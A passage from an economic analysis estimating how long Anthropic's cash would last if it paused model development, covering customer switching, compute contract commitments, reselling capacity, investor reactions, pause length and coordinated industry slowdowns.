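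Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts lowered Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, a cut of about 3%. A lab with an ageing model would have to cut prices faster. It would need cuts of about 12% a quarter to follow Zhu's price index, or 47% a quarter to match the cheapest rival on Epoch AI's figures.

A deeper price cut keeps some customers from leaving and raises use by the rest, though Lisk estimates that a 10% cut raises use by only 8%. Losses would probably start slowly, while the rivals' lead was still worth less than the cost of switching, and then speed up.

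### Three cases

The evidence is too imprecise to support a single rate of decline, so the table gives three cases with different rates, all starting from third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. The first row gives one of many combinations of terms that would produce each case.

| | Revenue flat | Falling 10% a quarter | Falling 20% a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending that leaves / growth in use / price cut, per quarter | 5% / 20% / 12% | 10% / 14% / 12% | 15% / 7% / 12% |
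| Quarterly revenue after one year | $17.0 billion | $11.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Quarterly revenue after two years | $17.0 billion | $7.3 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Cash runs out if costs stay flat | Never | Q3 2033 | Q1 2032 |
| Cash runs out if Anthropic pays its compute commitments as they fall due | Never, but only $8 billion is left at the end of 2030 | Q3 2029 | Q2 2029 |

The projection starts with $249.5 billion in cash. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it received about $91.6 billion from its stock market listing and sold a further $26.0 billion of shares privately, both before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). The projection leaves out interest, tax and Anthropic's $14.8 billion credit line.

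In the flat-cost row, quarterly costs are $14.5 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion minus its operating income of $2.5 billion before stock-based pay and charitable contributions (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). This only approximates Anthropic's cash spending, since it includes depreciation and leaves out spending on new equipment.

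Keeping costs flat is unrealistic, however, because Anthropic has signed contracts for far more computing than it uses now. The last row replaces its current computing bill with the cost of those contracts and keeps its other costs, such as salaries, at $4.6 billion a quarter.

### The commitments could bind before customers leave

Anthropic disclosed $895 billion of commitments in early November. Spread evenly over eight years, they would come to about $28 billion a quarter, well above its quarterly revenue, but the scheduled payments are smaller at first. A later amendment put the total at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $451.6 billion almost certainly includes the $70.7 billion, because the earlier amendment's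 payments up to 2030 also came to close to $451.6 billion.

That gives these quarterly averages:

- $17.7 billion until September 2027
- $29.3 billion from October 2027 to December 2030
- $7.5 billion from 2031 to 2045

Even with steady revenue, a lab would still run short of money. If its revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would fall short by about $5 billion a quarter in the first year and $17 billion a quarter after that. It would use up $241 billion by the end of 2030.

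A lab that keeps improving its models has to pay for the same contracts. From late 2027, Anthropic needs about $34 billion a quarter in sales to cover its commitments and other costs, which is twice its third-quarter revenue. It may well get there, since Sacra estimates that it was already earning about $20 billion a quarter by the end of October. The main danger of a pause would then be that it kept revenue from doubling, which could happen even if no customers left.

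Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. If revenue fell by 10% a quarter and its computing commitments stayed in place, Anthropic would be spending about $4 for each dollar of revenue after two years.

Anthropic took on most of this exposure recently. Deutscher reports that its purchase commitments, excluding leases, grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by September 2026. In December 2025, Amodei said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still pay if demand was lower than expected. But he said this before Anthropic signed its largest contracts with Google and Amazon, and even a low-growth scenario assumes some growth. A lab that wanted to be able to pause could sign fewer contracts, but it would risk having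 too little computing capacity if it didn't pause.

The cash could run out later or sooner than the table shows. Payments will probably build up gradually from late 2027 instead of matching the quarterly averages, which would make the cash last a little longer. Suppliers may also deliver late, which would delay payments because Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they hand over capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). But the schedule leaves out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of Google computing for 2028 to 2031. If Anthropic had to pay for that as well, the cash would run out in early 2030 even with flat revenue.

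### Halting training saves less than it seems to

A lab that stops training models ought to save a lot of money. Based on the figures in Anthropic's prospectus, research, training and the company's own use of Claude accounted for up to 73% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026.

The same proportion of the third-quarter computing bill would be about $7.2 billion, or 42 cents per dollar of revenue. A lab that stopped training would save less than this, because it would still need some computing for safety research, the usual reason for pausing. Menlo estimates that the industry earns $1.70 for each dollar it spends on training, which implies a saving of 59 cents per dollar of revenue. Anthropic can't save that much, because 59% of its third-quarter revenue is more than its entire computing bill.

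Saving $7.2 billion a quarter would cut the lab's costs to about $7.3 billion a quarter if its other costs stayed flat. If revenue fell 10% a quarter, the lab would then stay in profit for two years.

Under the real contracts, most of the saving from halting training disappears because Anthropic would still have to pay for the idle machines. It owes an average of $17.7 billion a quarter this year whether or not it trains anything, compared with a total computing bill of $9.9 billion in the third quarter. It could stop using capacity rented at short notice, which cost $5 billion that quarter, but the projection already assumes that it buys nothing beyond its commitments.

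### Reselling or renegotiating the spare capacity

Idle machines have some value, and a lab could rent them to a competitor. SpaceX, which trains the Grok models, has told investors that it uses its data centres for its own AI and rents some of the capacity to others (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic is one of those customers.

At today's prices, Anthropic might even profit from reselling its computing capacity, since short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. To make its money last until the end of 2030, it would need to recover only about 40 cents of each dollar due on those contracts from October 2027 onward if revenue fell 10% a quarter, or about 56 cents if revenue fell 20% a quarter.

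This plan has three problems. Computing capacity may be much less scarce by 2028, when Anthropic would have the most to rent out. Its suppliers may not let it sublet their machines. And the most likely customers are other labs, so a lab that paused for safety reasons and rented its computers to OpenAI would be helping a rival train the models it thought too dangerous to build. It could instead rent only to customers who don't train frontier models, such as drug companies or weather forecasters, but they would probably pay less and want less capacity.

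Renegotiation depends on the contract. Anthropic can leave SpaceX at 90 days' notice, but Sean's account of the filing shows how firm the three big cloud contracts are:

- If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google ($121.3 billion) or Amazon ($110.0 billion), it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't put it right.
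- It can cancel parts of its $44.9 billion Microsoft contract if Microsoft hasn't delivered the capacity.

Spread evenly, these minimums come to about $8.5 billion a quarter, less than a third of what Anthropic owes each quarter from late 2027. Roughly $214 billion of the rest is cancellable or conditional. In the best case, all of that would be due before 2031 and Anthropic would avoid paying any of it. If revenue fell 10% a quarter, Anthropic would then have about $60 billion left at the end of 2030.

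The suppliers might also agree to ease their contract terms, because a cloud company that bankrupts its customer gets its data centre back but loses years of payments. If computing is still scarce, the supplier can rent the space to someone else and has little reason to ease the terms, but Anthropic could then probably resell the capacity anyway. If there is a glut, Anthropic can't resell, but the supplier would lose more from a default and so has more reason to renegotiate.

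### Whether investors would pay for a pause

Investors were willing to buy shares in Anthropic while it was growing. It sold them at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 before falling to around $100, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). Without the money from the listing and the private sale, the cash would run out in the third quarter of 2028 in the 10% case, a year earlier than in the table.

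Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but that money stays in the company. They also can't easily vote a pause down. Anthropic's directors have some protection because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

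A lab that paused would probably struggle to raise more money. The prospectus given to November's investors called for rapid growth, and a pause would break with that plan. By 2029, a lab whose revenue was falling 10% a quarter would be short by nearly $30 billion a quarter, so another sale as large as November's, at $118 billion, would cover the shortfall for only about a year. It is hard to see who would invest that much on those terms, except perhaps a government or investors who had been promised a restart date.

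The companies most likely to help Anthropic are the suppliers it owes money to. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other chip companies bought the $26 billion of privately sold shares, so they would lose money as both shareholders and suppliers if Anthropic failed.

A falling share price would also raise costs, because staff who no longer wanted shares might ask for cash instead. Third-quarter expenses included about $1 billion in stock-based pay, but this accounting charge may understate what the shares are worth to staff, so replacing them with cash could cost more. Even several billion dollars a quarter would matter less than the computing contracts. The bigger risk, which cash projections don't capture, is that researchers leave, as they did at Inflection.

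Kelvin Wong, an analyst at the trading company OANDA, told Xinhua that a sustained fall in Anthropic's share price could make investors reassess AI companies generally. If a pause in improving its models led to that reassessment, rivals would also find it harder to raise money and might slow down too. If investors blamed the fall on Anthropic alone, they would move money to its rivals instead.

### Three months or two years

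The length of a pause matters a great deal, but it is missing from most arguments about pausing. The table below assumes that revenue falls 10% a quarter during the pause. The lab then releases a competitive model, and its revenue grows 20% a quarter, less than half of Anthropic's growth rate in the third quarter. The table also assumes that the lab pays all its commitments throughout.

| Length of halt | Quarterly revenue when it ends | Cash when it ends | What happens next |
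|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $15.3 billion | $243 billion | Cash never falls below about $238 billion |
| Six months | $13.8 billion | $234 billion | Cash falls to about $210 billion, then recovers |
| One year | $11.2 billion | $213 billion | Cash falls to about $142 billion, then recovers |
| Two years | $7.3 billion | $112 billion | Cash runs out in Q1 2030 |

A lab with this much cash can therefore afford to stop improving its models for up to a year if its customers come back. After two years it still has $112 billion, but its costs are more than four times its revenue. Its revenue would have to grow by about 23% a quarter for it to recover before the money runs out.

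The assumption that customers come back is safer for a short halt than a long one. Many firms need several weeks or more to replace a model, so a three-month halt would end before some of them finished switching. Google's share of spending on OpenRouter also jumped within a week of a strong release. But according to Azhar, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models released in the previous six months. After a six-month halt, Anthropic would have no models that new to sell, and its customers would have had time to tune their software to a rival's models.

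The lab would lose more in growth than in cash, though the amount is very uncertain. Suppose its revenue would otherwise have grown 10% a quarter. If a three-month delay costs it 10% of its revenue and customers return as soon as the delay ends, it loses about $3.4 billion. If it instead resumes growing from the lower level and never catches up, it loses about $39 billion over two years. With a two-year halt, it loses about $127 billion over the same period.

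Some forms of restraint cost a lab even less revenue. According to Deutscher, Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain research tasks that its models now do automatically. That might delay its next model by days or weeks, and customers might never notice.

### A stronger model in reserve

A lab can also keep training but hold back its best model, then release it if revenue falls too far. Under Anthropic's contracts, this costs little more than stopping training, because the company has to pay for most of the computing either way. Electricity, data and researchers cost extra, but much less than the computing commitments. The contracts therefore make a pause expensive but leave little to save by not training during it, which is a problem for anyone who wants labs to stop training.

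The reserve loses value quickly, however. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of matching a new level of performance falls by about two-thirds in the first three months after a model reaches it. A model that was three months ahead of its rivals when the lab stored it would be roughly level with them three months later. It would still stop customers from leaving, but the lab could no longer charge extra for being first. After a year in storage, the model would be outdated unless the lab had kept improving it.

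A model held in reserve also helps only if the lab is willing to sell it. If the lab held the model back because it couldn't make it safe, then as revenue fell it would have to choose between releasing the model anyway and selling something weaker. A lab that expects to give in under that pressure hasn't really paused. The reserve is most useful when the lab needs a known amount of time for testing, and least useful when nobody knows how to fix the problem.

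### If every lab slowed down

When one lab pauses, its customers can switch to a competitor's better model. The share of spending lost this way should fall sharply if all the leading labs paused together, because customers would have no better model to switch to. They would still find new uses for the models they had, though more slowly than if the models were improving.

If 2% of spending leaves each quarter while use grows by 10% and prices fall by 5%, revenue rises by about 2% a quarter. But labs that can't compete on quality may compete harder on price. They have room to do so, because serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If prices fell by 20% a quarter instead, revenue would fall by about 14%, which is worse than the middle case for a lab that pauses alone. Such deep cuts seem unlikely to last, since every lab would have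 computing bills to pay.

Open-weight models would be the main threat. In Menlo's figures, their share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, though they still received only 4% of the spending. If their developers, many of them Chinese, didn't join the slowdown, their models might catch up with the paused ones within a year or so, at a fraction of the price. A slowdown among American labs alone would therefore protect those labs' revenue only for a while.

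Coordination also wouldn't release the labs from their computing contracts. Revenue growth of 2% a quarter is only a little better than the flat case, in which Anthropic has almost no cash left by the end of 2030. Labs would also find it harder to resell capacity, because they would all have spare machines at the same time. But the suppliers would have no other large customers, so they might have to accept later or smaller payments from every lab. A government that arranged a slowdown could include those payment changes in the deal.

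### The inputs that matter most

The table below starts from the case where revenue falls 10% a quarter and Anthropic pays all its commitments, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Cash runs out |
|---|---|
| None | Q3 2029 |
| Revenue falls 20% a quarter | Q2 2029 |
| No revenue at all from October 2026 | Q4 2028 |
| Revenue stays flat | Never |
| Costs other than computing fall by half | Q4 2029 |
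| Cash earns 4% interest a year | Q4 2029 |
| No money from the November share sales | Q3 2028 |
| A second $118 billion from investors | Q3 2030 |
| Anthropic avoids or resells half of what it owes from October 2027 | Q2 2032 |

How long the money lasts depends most on the computing contracts. Once revenue is falling, how fast it falls makes little difference, because by 2028 the lab is paying most of its bills from savings anyway. Even if every customer left on the first day, the cash would last about two years. Halving all spending outside those contracts, including salaries, would make the cash last one more quarter.

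Whether revenue falls at all matters much more than how fast it falls. A lab whose revenue holds steady takes in more than twice as much by the end of 2030 as one whose revenue falls 10% a quarter. The evidence on switching is weakest on whether revenue would fall at all, because it mostly covers labs that kept releasing models in a growing market.

Trouble would also start before these dates. US accounting rules require a company to disclose substantial doubt about whether it can pay its bills over the following year. A lab on course to run out of money in the third quarter of 2029 might have to give that warning in the second half of 2028, and customers choosing a supplier for the next few years would see it.
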